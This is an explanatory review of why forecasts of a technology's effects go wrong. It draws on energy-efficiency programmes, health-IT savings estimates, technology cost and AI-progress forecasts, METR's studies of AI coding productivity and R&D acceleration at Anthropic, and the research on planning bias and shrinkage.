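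Christensen and colleagues divided the shortfall into its possible causes, using records from more than 9,800 homes in Illinois. For each home, they used machine learning to predict how much energy it would have used without the work, and compared this with the meter readings. They then estimated the most that each cause could explain:

- Errors in the engineering model could explain up to 41% of the shortfall. The model did especially badly on wall insulation. In homes where the programme spent more than $1,500 on it, the shortfall was about 20 percentage points larger.
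- Poor workmanship could explain up to 43%. This is how much the shortfall would shrink if every contractor did as well as the best 5%. Christensen and colleagues predicted each contractor's quality from jobs in earlier years, so that contractors did not get credit for being sent to easy houses.
- The rebound effect could explain up to 6%.

These are upper limits, and the causes can overlap. Badly fitted wall insulation, for example, might count as both poor workmanship and an error in the model. The estimates still suggest that residents' behaviour was a small part of the problem, at least for heating. The rebound effect may matter more for air conditioners, since people have a reason to run them for longer when cooling a room costs less.

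The Illinois model worked from a description of the building and did not use the household's energy bills. Comparing its estimate of current use with last year's bills would have exposed some errors before work began. Officials had known about the problem since the 1990s, when the programme's own evaluations found savings below projections.

Energy-saving work can be worth its cost even when the projected savings were much too high. Christensen and colleagues estimate that 42% of the Illinois homes saved enough energy to justify the cost.

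### Eighty-one billion dollars a year

The engineers' model describes the effect of well-installed insulation. Forecasts about larger technologies often rely on similar assumptions about how people will use the technology, and those assumptions can be hard to see in the final number.

In 2005, the US research organisation RAND estimated what would happen if American hospitals and doctors replaced paper files with electronic health records. According to Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005), in *Health Information Technology*, greater efficiency alone could save $77 billion a year, mostly through shorter hospital stays, less paperwork for nurses and better use of drugs. Savings from improved safety brought the total to more than $81 billion, about 4% of the country's health spending. Health Imaging reported that five companies paid for the study, including Cerner, which sold electronic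 record systems.

The estimate assumed that 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices would have electronic records after 15 years. It also assumed that different systems could exchange data, that staff would use them effectively, and that health care would change to take advantage of them. Hillestad and colleagues wrote in their journal article that these were "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen".

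RAND's researchers described how their assumptions might fail. Few existing systems could share information, and the researchers warned that buying incompatible ones piecemeal could make a common standard harder to achieve later. They also noted that doctors and hospitals would pay for the systems while patients and insurers received most of the savings. RAND's headline figure was an estimate of what would happen if the country overcame these obstacles.

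The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of proposed laws for the US Congress, examined the forecast in 2008. CBO's *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* concluded that it significantly overstated the savings that a law promoting electronic records would bring. Some of the objections were about what RAND had left out:

- RAND used only studies that had found benefits. It treated studies that found no benefit, or harm, as cases where the hospital had not yet introduced the system properly.
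- RAND assumed that a hospital stay 10% shorter would cost 10% less. But if a patient has the same tests and operations in fewer days, the hospital still has to pay for them.
- A small practice may not be able to cut staff when it stops using paper files, because the person who fetches the files also answers patients and sends out bills.
- Most US doctors earned a fee for each service, so a doctor who avoided a needless test would lose income.

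CBO also objected that RAND compared a future with widespread electronic records to one in which adoption stayed at its 2004 level, even though adoption was already rising. CBO's *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) explains that a new law should be credited only with savings that wouldn't have happened anyway. If 60% of hospitals would have bought electronic records without a law and 90% buy them with it, RAND's method would count the savings at nearly all of the 90%, while CBO's would count only those at the extra 30%.

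Hillestad replied that the estimate might be "relatively conservative" because it left out other benefits, such as more efficient billing, according to KFF Health News' *CBO Finds Health Information Technology Unlikely To Generate Significant Savings*.

In RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013), Art Kellermann and Spencer Jones said that the savings RAND had forecast had not appeared. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and health care providers that had not changed how they worked. In a talk that year, *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information* (2013), they said that the original analysis was not at fault and that the savings should arrive once these problems were fixed.

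This defense is too generous, because someone can defend almost any conditional forecast by saying that its conditions have not yet been met. Deciding to ignore studies with disappointing results was also a flaw in the analysis, regardless of how adoption turned out.

But the evidence against the forecast is also inconclusive. RAND noted that annual health spending had grown by $800 billion since 2005, but without electronic records it might have grown by more, say $850 billion. The reassessment also came only halfway through the forecast's 15-year period, when only about 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had even a basic system.

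The adoption condition has since been met. The US government's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* reports that 91% of office-based physicians and more than 99% of non-federal acute care hospitals had certified electronic records by 2024. If the savings depended only on adoption, they should be visible by now.

Studies of individual hospitals have conflicting results. *The effects of health information technology on the costs and quality* (Agha, 2014) followed about 3,900 hospitals that adopted the technology at different times between 1998 and 2005. Bills rose by about 1.3% after adoption, which could be due to chance, and there was no sign of savings even five years later. However, these were early systems, and few other hospitals had one to exchange data with.

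By contrast, *Association of Electronic Health Records With Cost Savings in a National Sample* (2014) reports that treating patients cost 9.66% less in hospitals with advanced electronic records. Those hospitals may also have been better managed, which would make the records look more useful than they were. *The Impact of Health Information Sharing on Hospital Costs* (2021) reports that most studies found some benefit, while others found no effect or higher costs.

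None of these studies measures the national saving that RAND forecast. Its figure of $81 billion was probably too high as a prediction of what would happen, but nobody knows by how much.

### What a technology will cost

Cost forecasts can be checked more reliably, because solar panels and wind turbines have prices. Governments often get these forecasts through expert elicitation, in which specialists give their best guess of a future cost and a range that should contain the actual cost.

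In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with those of simple statistical models. They made forecasts from the data available at various past dates and checked them against actual costs in 2019.

The models used one of two rules. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law makes cost proportional to x^(−b), where x is total production to date and b measures how quickly producers learn. If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%, so a panel that costs $100 now will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two.

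The two rules give similar forecasts when production grows steadily. If total production grows by 40% a year and b is 0.32, Wright's law implies that the cost falls by about 10% every year, a constant yearly decline like the one Moore's law predicts. The forecasts differ when growth speeds up or stalls, and someone using Wright's law then has to forecast production as well.

The models' middle forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies, and the models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often. The experts were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow.

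For five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts for 2019 from both the experts and a formula based on past trends were higher than the actual costs, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. CMCC is an Italian climate research centre where one of the researchers worked. Since the formula erred in the same direction, a human reluctance to believe in progress cannot entirely explain the experts' error.

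Six related technologies over at most ten years are not much evidence. The same government subsidies and manufacturing growth may have lowered several of the costs at once, and Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. However, two other papers also suggest that forecasts have underestimated how far costs would fall. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, wind specialists in 2020 predicted costs about 50% lower than specialists had predicted in 2015. As late as 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* described many forecasts for solar panels and batteries as too pessimistic.

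In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir gives a social explanation for cautious price forecasts. He says experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% price fall in ten years, even though solar power's price has already fallen that much in that time.

Experts may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for similar technologies. When researchers tested the method on solar and wind power, the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

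An accurate cost forecast is not enough to predict how widely a technology will spread. Quartz notes that even where renewable energy costs fell faster than experts forecast, adoption lagged because of climate politics and resistance from established energy companies. Many adoption projections also share the ambiguity of RAND's estimate. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* explains that they often describe the best path under certain conditions, which readers can easily mistake for the most likely one.

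### When a technology will arrive

Old predictions about when a technology will arrive are often too vague to score. Suppose someone wrote in 1995 that household robots would be common by 2020. One judge might count robot vacuum cleaners and mark the prediction correct, while another might expect a machine that can cook and do the laundry. Excluding vague predictions, as Buckley did with environmental impact statements, avoids arbitrary scores but leaves a sample of unusually careful forecasters.

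Tournaments avoid much of this problem by fixing the questions in advance. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with some of the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

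The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but both badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
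| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Brier scale, a forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens scores 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, which is not much better.

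The four outcomes were clearly related, since the same general improvement in AI models raised all the scores. It is therefore fairer to say that the forecasters missed one very large development than that they made four separate mistakes. The superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen only if the outcomes were unrelated.

They made the opposite error about climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

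The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which may help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

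The tournament hardly tested forecasts of AI's effects. A gold-level score shows what an AI system can do in an exam, but is little guide to what will happen to mathematicians or their students. Some questions that resolve in 2030, such as how many people in rich countries will be working or looking for work, come closer to testing this, but the answer will also depend on everything else that changes employment.

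### Do the errors have a common direction?

People may tend to underestimate how fast a technology will improve and overestimate how much good it will do. Forecasts about solar power and AI fit the first half of this pattern, and forecasts about insulation and health records fit the second. Regulators' failure to foresee cheaper ways of complying, such as car makers' switch to different paints, also looks like a case of underestimating technical progress.

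The first half is weaker. The same forecasters who underestimated AI progress expected hydrogen and carbon capture to improve faster than they did. Raising every forecast of technical progress in response to the AI surprise would have made the climate technology forecasts worse.

The second half has more support, since every programme in the table of energy savings fell short. One plausible reason is that engineers and analysts start from what a technology can do when everything goes well, and most mistakes in installing or using it reduce the benefit. But Morgenstern's review of US environmental rules includes several whose benefits officials had underestimated.

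The forecasts also left out some benefits. Better insulation may make a house less draughty and its residents healthier, but projections of energy use don't include these benefits. CBO thought RAND's estimate of savings was too high, but it also noted that electronic records could help researchers find out which treatments work best, a benefit that studies had barely examined.

Even where the direction of the error is clear, its size is hard to predict. Halving every engineering projection would have been about right in Illinois, too low in Massachusetts, and still too high in Michigan.

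## Can people judge what AI tools do to their own work?

Programmers who have used an AI tool for months still have to guess how much time it saves. They have seen how long each task took with the tool but not how long it would have taken without it, and they can guess wrong even if they remember the work perfectly. Companies often just ask them for an estimate, because they have experienced the effects that a forecaster has to imagine.

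### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, has compared programmers' forecasts of how AI would affect their speed with measurements. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, well-known software projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

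The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive with AI by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

| | Effect of allowing AI on the time a task takes |
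|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made. The outside experts were further off than the developers, although the experts had detailed information about the study and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast.

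The developers had some skill at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about how AI would affect their work, and many hours of using it barely changed their opinion.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. Some said working with AI took less effort. They may have missed the slowdown because they mistook easier work for faster work, though the trial did not test this.

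The programmer Simon Willison suggested that AI tools take longer to learn than people expect. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, and the one with over 50 hours of experience with it worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience of their tools than these developers had. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had used Cursor before. Inexperience could explain the slowdown, but it doesn't explain why the developers thought AI had made them faster.

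The trial covered a few people working on code they knew extremely well, where an AI model had the least to add, and the tools it tested are now far out of date, so it doesn't show how much AI helps programmers today. People can also underestimate how much AI tools help them, as participants did in an earlier study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, described in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026).

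### A second trial with missing tasks

METR started another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published results for more than 800 tasks the following February (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference to the time taken.

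METR believes the true speed-up is larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

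A trial can miss most of an AI tool's effect if developers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

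This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI would speed up most, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that. But turning down paid work to avoid giving up a tool is stronger evidence than merely praising it. METR is probably right that the speed-up is larger, though the data cannot show by how much.

The measurements were also harder to make. Some developers now did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, so they found it difficult to say how many hours the task had taken.

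### Speed and value

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

People can be right about how much AI speeds up their work and still gain much less value than the speed-up suggests, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours of a working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, by hand. If they also do 36 hours of ordinary work, they complete 156 hours of work in a 40-hour week, a speed-up of 3.9 times. But nobody would have spent 120 hours on that website, and it may have added very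 little to the project.

METR doubts that even the value figures are as high as they look, for several reasons:

- METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic, or they may have overcorrected.
- Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated it.
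- Two questions that should have produced roughly equivalent answers did not.
- Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI.

Respondents also estimated, in retrospect, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR notes that this agrees with what the developers in its first trial believed at about that time. But those developers were actually slower with AI, so the agreement is not evidence that either group's impression is accurate.

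### Staff surveys at AI companies

AI companies have a particular reason to ask this question, because if AI speeds up their research, each model could help to build the next one sooner. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported a 50% gain in productivity. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, nobody would otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, and this is the work for which speed and value are most likely to differ. By March 2026, the median respondent to a staff survey reported that AI had multiplied their output by four.

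Anthropic has also used a staff survey as evidence about safety. In its February 2026 risk report, it relied partly on what employees said about using its models to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from those models automating research. In a review published that May, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence either way because too few people had answered and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

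The AI safety organisation Redwood Research responded to the fourfold figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which suggests that a third party should survey or interview employees and managers instead.

Company records offer another way to estimate the gain. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since more code is not necessarily better.

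The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much a researcher's total output would increase if they produced eight times as much code. His simplest calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. It uses a standard economic formula in which M times as much code leads to M^β times as much total output, where β is the share of time researchers used to spend coding. This gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research.

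The estimate depends heavily on whether the new lines of code are worth as much as the old ones. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a comparable task when allowed to use AI. If the same were true at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be 4.4 times and the estimate would fall to about 2. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, but some colleagues at METR disagree with the method.

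Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This rise can't be explained by AI users simply being better workers to begin with. But people may adopt a tool just when they have a lot of work that suits it, which would make its effect look larger than it is.

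### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team reviewed internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on computing power and staffing. It also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

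The main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

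Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate for their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they voted with emoji in informal polls that October and said, on average, that the company's most capable model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

The two figures could both be right, because they measure different things. Suppose a researcher spends five days setting up an experiment and then waits five days for a model to train. If AI makes the setup 12 times as fast, the whole experiment takes about 5.4 days instead of 10. The researcher can correctly report doing their own work 12 times as fast, even though the experiment finishes only 1.8 times as fast.

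METR's estimate relies on judgment, because measuring AI's effect directly would require a comparison with Anthropic doing the same research without AI. The team compared recent progress with the earlier trend and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. In its opinion, AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff as a whole did not agree on how much was due to AI.

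Outsiders also have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

Small errors matter when decisions depend on a cut-off. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

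Estimates that discount staff enthusiasm can also be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR is right about the doubling, those forecasts were much too low.

### More code, fewer extra releases

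The gap between personal speed and final results also appears outside AI companies. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers, before and after the adoption.

Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of edits) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app use.

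They attribute this to the parts of the work that still need people. Their estimates imply that extra AI effort adds little unless people do more too. Wilmers and colleagues describe one such limit on what AI can add at Anthropic, where even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

By the study's figures, a programmer who judged the tools by the amount of code written would report being 2.8 times as productive, close to the threefold speed-up that the median person in METR's survey reported, while a manager who counted releases would put the figure at 1.3. The study was not an experiment, however, and some of the extra code may lead to releases later.

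*Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) describes a study by Stray and colleagues of 703 code repositories at a Norwegian public agency. Developers felt more productive with AI, but their measured coding activity did not increase significantly over two years.

### Which self-reports to use

People's reports of what they did are much more reliable than their estimates of what AI changed. METR's first trial relied on developers' reports of how many hours each task took, and other measures of time gave similar results. METR also learned about the withheld tasks only because it asked. A company can reasonably ask staff which tasks they use AI for, how often they have to redo its work, and what they do now that they would have skipped before.

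Changes in people's answers may be informative if the same people answer the same question each time, since a constant bias would affect every round equally. METR hopes to repeat its survey in this way. Anthropic's figures cannot be compared this way because they come from different groups of employees.

People's estimates of how much faster or more productive AI has made them are the weakest kind of self-report, and there is no reliable way to correct them. In METR's first trial, developers' estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable. If someone says they work three times as fast, they are claiming to need 67% less time. Subtracting 40 points would leave 27%, or a speed-up of about 1.4 times. But METR knows of only one field experiment that compared estimates with measurements for the same people, and this correction would rest entirely on 16 developers and the tools of early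 2025.

METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity instead of the workers. There is a good argument for the first suggestion, but the second needs testing because the outside experts in the 2025 trial were even more optimistic than the developers.

METR has also suggested taking AI tools away from some survey respondents for a month to find out how much they would really give up to keep them. A company that chose those people at random could compare their work with that of colleagues who kept the tools, and so learn how far off its staff's estimates of the tools' effects were.

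## Why do forecasts of effects go wrong, and what makes them better?

In 1936, the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, an early attempt to explain why organised plans have effects that nobody expected. His explanations included ignorance, error and ideological blindness. Researchers have since found more specific causes and tested some of them in experiments.

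People often foresee effects they do not want, so a bad outcome does not prove that a forecast failed. A doctor who prescribes a drug, for example, expects some patients to have side effects. Social scientists nevertheless often treat "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms. The sex imbalance in China, where 118 boys were born for every 100 girls in 2010, is a standard example of an unintended consequence of the one-child policy. According to Susan Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008), officials had expected it, went ahead with the policy anyway and forbade scholars to study the imbalance. An impact assessment can therefore omit an effect that its writers foresaw, and better forecasting methods would not fix that.

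### Planning from the case at hand

People usually forecast by imagining how their own plan will unfold. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a paper on risk-taking, calls this the inside view and attributes overly optimistic forecasts to it. The outside view starts instead from what happened in similar cases.

The inside view is optimistic partly because each step of a plan can look likely even when the whole plan is unlikely to work. For example, a new feature might save people time only if they notice it, understand it, try it and keep using it. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four is 41%.

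The clearest experiments on the inside view test forecasts of how long tasks take rather than forecasts of the effects of changes. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7% were about past projects, and 3% were about what might go wrong. On average, the students were 84% sure they would finish by the time they predicted, but only 44% did.

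In another experiment, 123 students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer exercise. Buehler and colleagues randomly varied what the students did just before predicting:

| Before predicting | Average delay beyond the prediction | Average miss, early or late | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 1.3 days | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled similar assignments | 1.0 days | 2.0 days | 38% |
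| Recalled them and described how this one could go the same way | 0.1 days | 1.9 days | 60% |

Remembering the past made little difference unless students also connected it to the new task. Making the connection removed the optimism but did not make the predictions more accurate. They were now too late about as often as too early. These students had also imagined the work going less smoothly, and this alone might have made them more cautious.

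Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, looks up how they turned out, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. For example, a planner using Flyvbjerg's average rail overrun of 45% would raise a $1 billion estimate to $1.45 billion. According to *The outside view*, planners have used the method for Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail railway. These few cases do not show that it makes forecasts more accurate, which would require comparing adjusted and unadjusted forecasts across many projects.

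A forecast also depends on which past cases it is based on. Buehler's students remembered usually finishing assignments about one day before the deadline, but they finished the one in the study almost four days before it. Copying their record would have made their forecasts much too pessimistic. A planner similarly has to decide whether to compare a new tram with all railways, with other trams, or with other projects in the same city.

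### Why the best-looking idea disappoints

People choose changes that were rated highly, and this selection alone is enough to make the results disappointing. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates of all the options are unbiased. This effect is often called the winner's curse.

Suppose a team rates three ideas, none of which would have any effect. The ratings are right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest rating will average about 8.5, so the team will expect a gain of about 8.5 and get nothing. A 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler confirms that the disappointment is smaller when the ideas' true effects differ a lot. The idea rated highest is then more likely to be the best one.

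If a team knows how much ideas differ and how unreliable its ratings are, it can work out how much to discount a high rating. Suppose the true effects of its ideas vary with a standard deviation of 5, and the rating errors with one of 10. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so the variance of the ratings is 25 + 100 = 125. Real differences between ideas account for 25 of this, or a share of 0.2:

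weight on the rating = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2

Forecasters should therefore expect an idea rated 10 points above average to deliver only 2 points more than the average idea. The other 8 points are, on average, error. Pulling forecasts towards the average in this way is called shrinkage.

The ratings are still useful. If the team rates 100 ideas, the top rating will be about 28 points above average, and the idea that received it will be about 5.6 points better than average. This is a fifth of the advantage the rating indicated, but an idea picked at random would, on average, have no advantage.

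This example also shows how informative forecasts can be less accurate than a forecast of "no effect", as in Bowen's study. The correlation between ratings and true effects is about 0.45, but if the team takes the ratings at face value, its mean squared error is 100. Forecasting the average effect for every idea would reduce the error to 25, and shrinking the ratings toward the average would reduce it to 20.

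To use shrinkage, a team needs a record of past ratings and results. The team can also use this record to check whether it rates everything too highly. If past ratings averaged 8 and past results averaged 1, an idea rated 18 is 10 points above the average rating. With a weight of 0.2, its expected effect is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods for these adjustments. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes another article, published a year after theirs, that also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Such an analysis uses all the options together to estimate how much they differ, then uses the result to adjust the estimate for each option.

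The gain from shrinkage in this example is calculated on the assumption that true effects follow a bell curve. If most ideas do nothing but a few are enormously valuable, like Bing's new ad headlines, a fixed weight of 0.2 will underestimate the rare big successes. Shrinkage can change the ranking of ideas only if some ratings are more reliable than others. For instance, we should expect a gain of 4 points from an idea rated 20 points above average on weak evidence, with a weight of 0.2, but 5 points from one rated 10 points above average with a weight of 0.5.

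### Responses and links that a plan leaves out

Some forecasts go wrong because people adapt to a change in ways the forecaster did not consider. For this reason, the EPA mispredicted how firms would comply with 10 of 13 rules. Adaptation can make results better or worse than forecast, so forecasters cannot correct for it with a standard discount. It made the pesticide limit for cattle cheaper than officials had expected, while the rebound effect reduces the energy that insulation saves.

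Adaptation is also easy to blame without evidence. In the Illinois homes, for example, it explained little of the shortfall in energy savings.

Hidden dependencies cause a different kind of error, in which the forecaster leaves out an effect. The number of possible links grows much faster than the system does. Ten components can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950, so nobody can think about them all. People also miss links they would recognise on a list, as Tóth's programmers did.

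Pooling several people's lists of predicted effects should help. If three people each independently find 30% of the real effects, their combined list will contain about 66% of them. In practice the gain will be smaller because people tend to notice the same obvious effects. The combined list will also contain everyone's false alarms.

A pilot can reveal both adaptation and hidden dependencies, because real people and systems respond to it. Its result is only an estimate, so the team should combine it with its earlier forecast. For example, the idea rated 10 points above average had an expected gain of 2. Suppose a pilot then measures a gain of 8, with a standard error of 5. The error in the earlier forecast has a variance of 20, and the pilot's error has a variance of 25. The pilot therefore gets a weight of 20 / (20 + 25), or about 0.44, and the new forecast is 2 + 0.44 × 6, or about 4.7.

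Pilots can miss effects that take years or thousands of users to appear. Forecasters can also misinterpret a pilot's results. Some who heard about the unsuccessful robocall pilot in Pakistan seem to have wrongly concluded that few people would answer the calls.

### Incentives and feedback

People who want a project approved have a reason to exaggerate its benefits. Lovallo and Kahneman, two scholars of decision-making, argue that organisational pressure and psychological biases both make managers' forecasts too optimistic. Official cost estimates for railways and for regulations err in opposite directions, which fits this explanation.

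That pattern does not show how much of the error is deliberate, or even due to incentives, because selection alone can produce overruns. People are also optimistic when they have little to gain from it. In one of Buehler's experiments, students underestimated how long they would take by about the same amount whether or not they knew the researchers would check their predictions.

Forecasters might learn to be less optimistic if they regularly found out how wrong they had been. But regulators rarely check their estimates against the results, and a product team may have moved on to other work by the time a change causes trouble. Even quick feedback can mislead people who have nothing to compare it with, as happened to the programmers in METR's first trial.

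People can also explain away their missed forecasts. Buehler's students who finished late rated their reasons as more temporary, and more specific to that task, than students who finished on time rated theirs. Someone who thinks a delay was a one-off has no reason to change the next forecast. For example, a student who was late because of a broken printer might not allow for delays when planning the next essay.

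### What forecasting tournaments have shown

Tournaments solve the feedback problem by asking questions with clear answers and scoring everyone. The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It competed in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began in 2011. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that in the first two years, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The same people tended to do well over time.

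Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how the project randomly assigned some people to training and some to teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Team members could share information and criticise one another's reasoning online.

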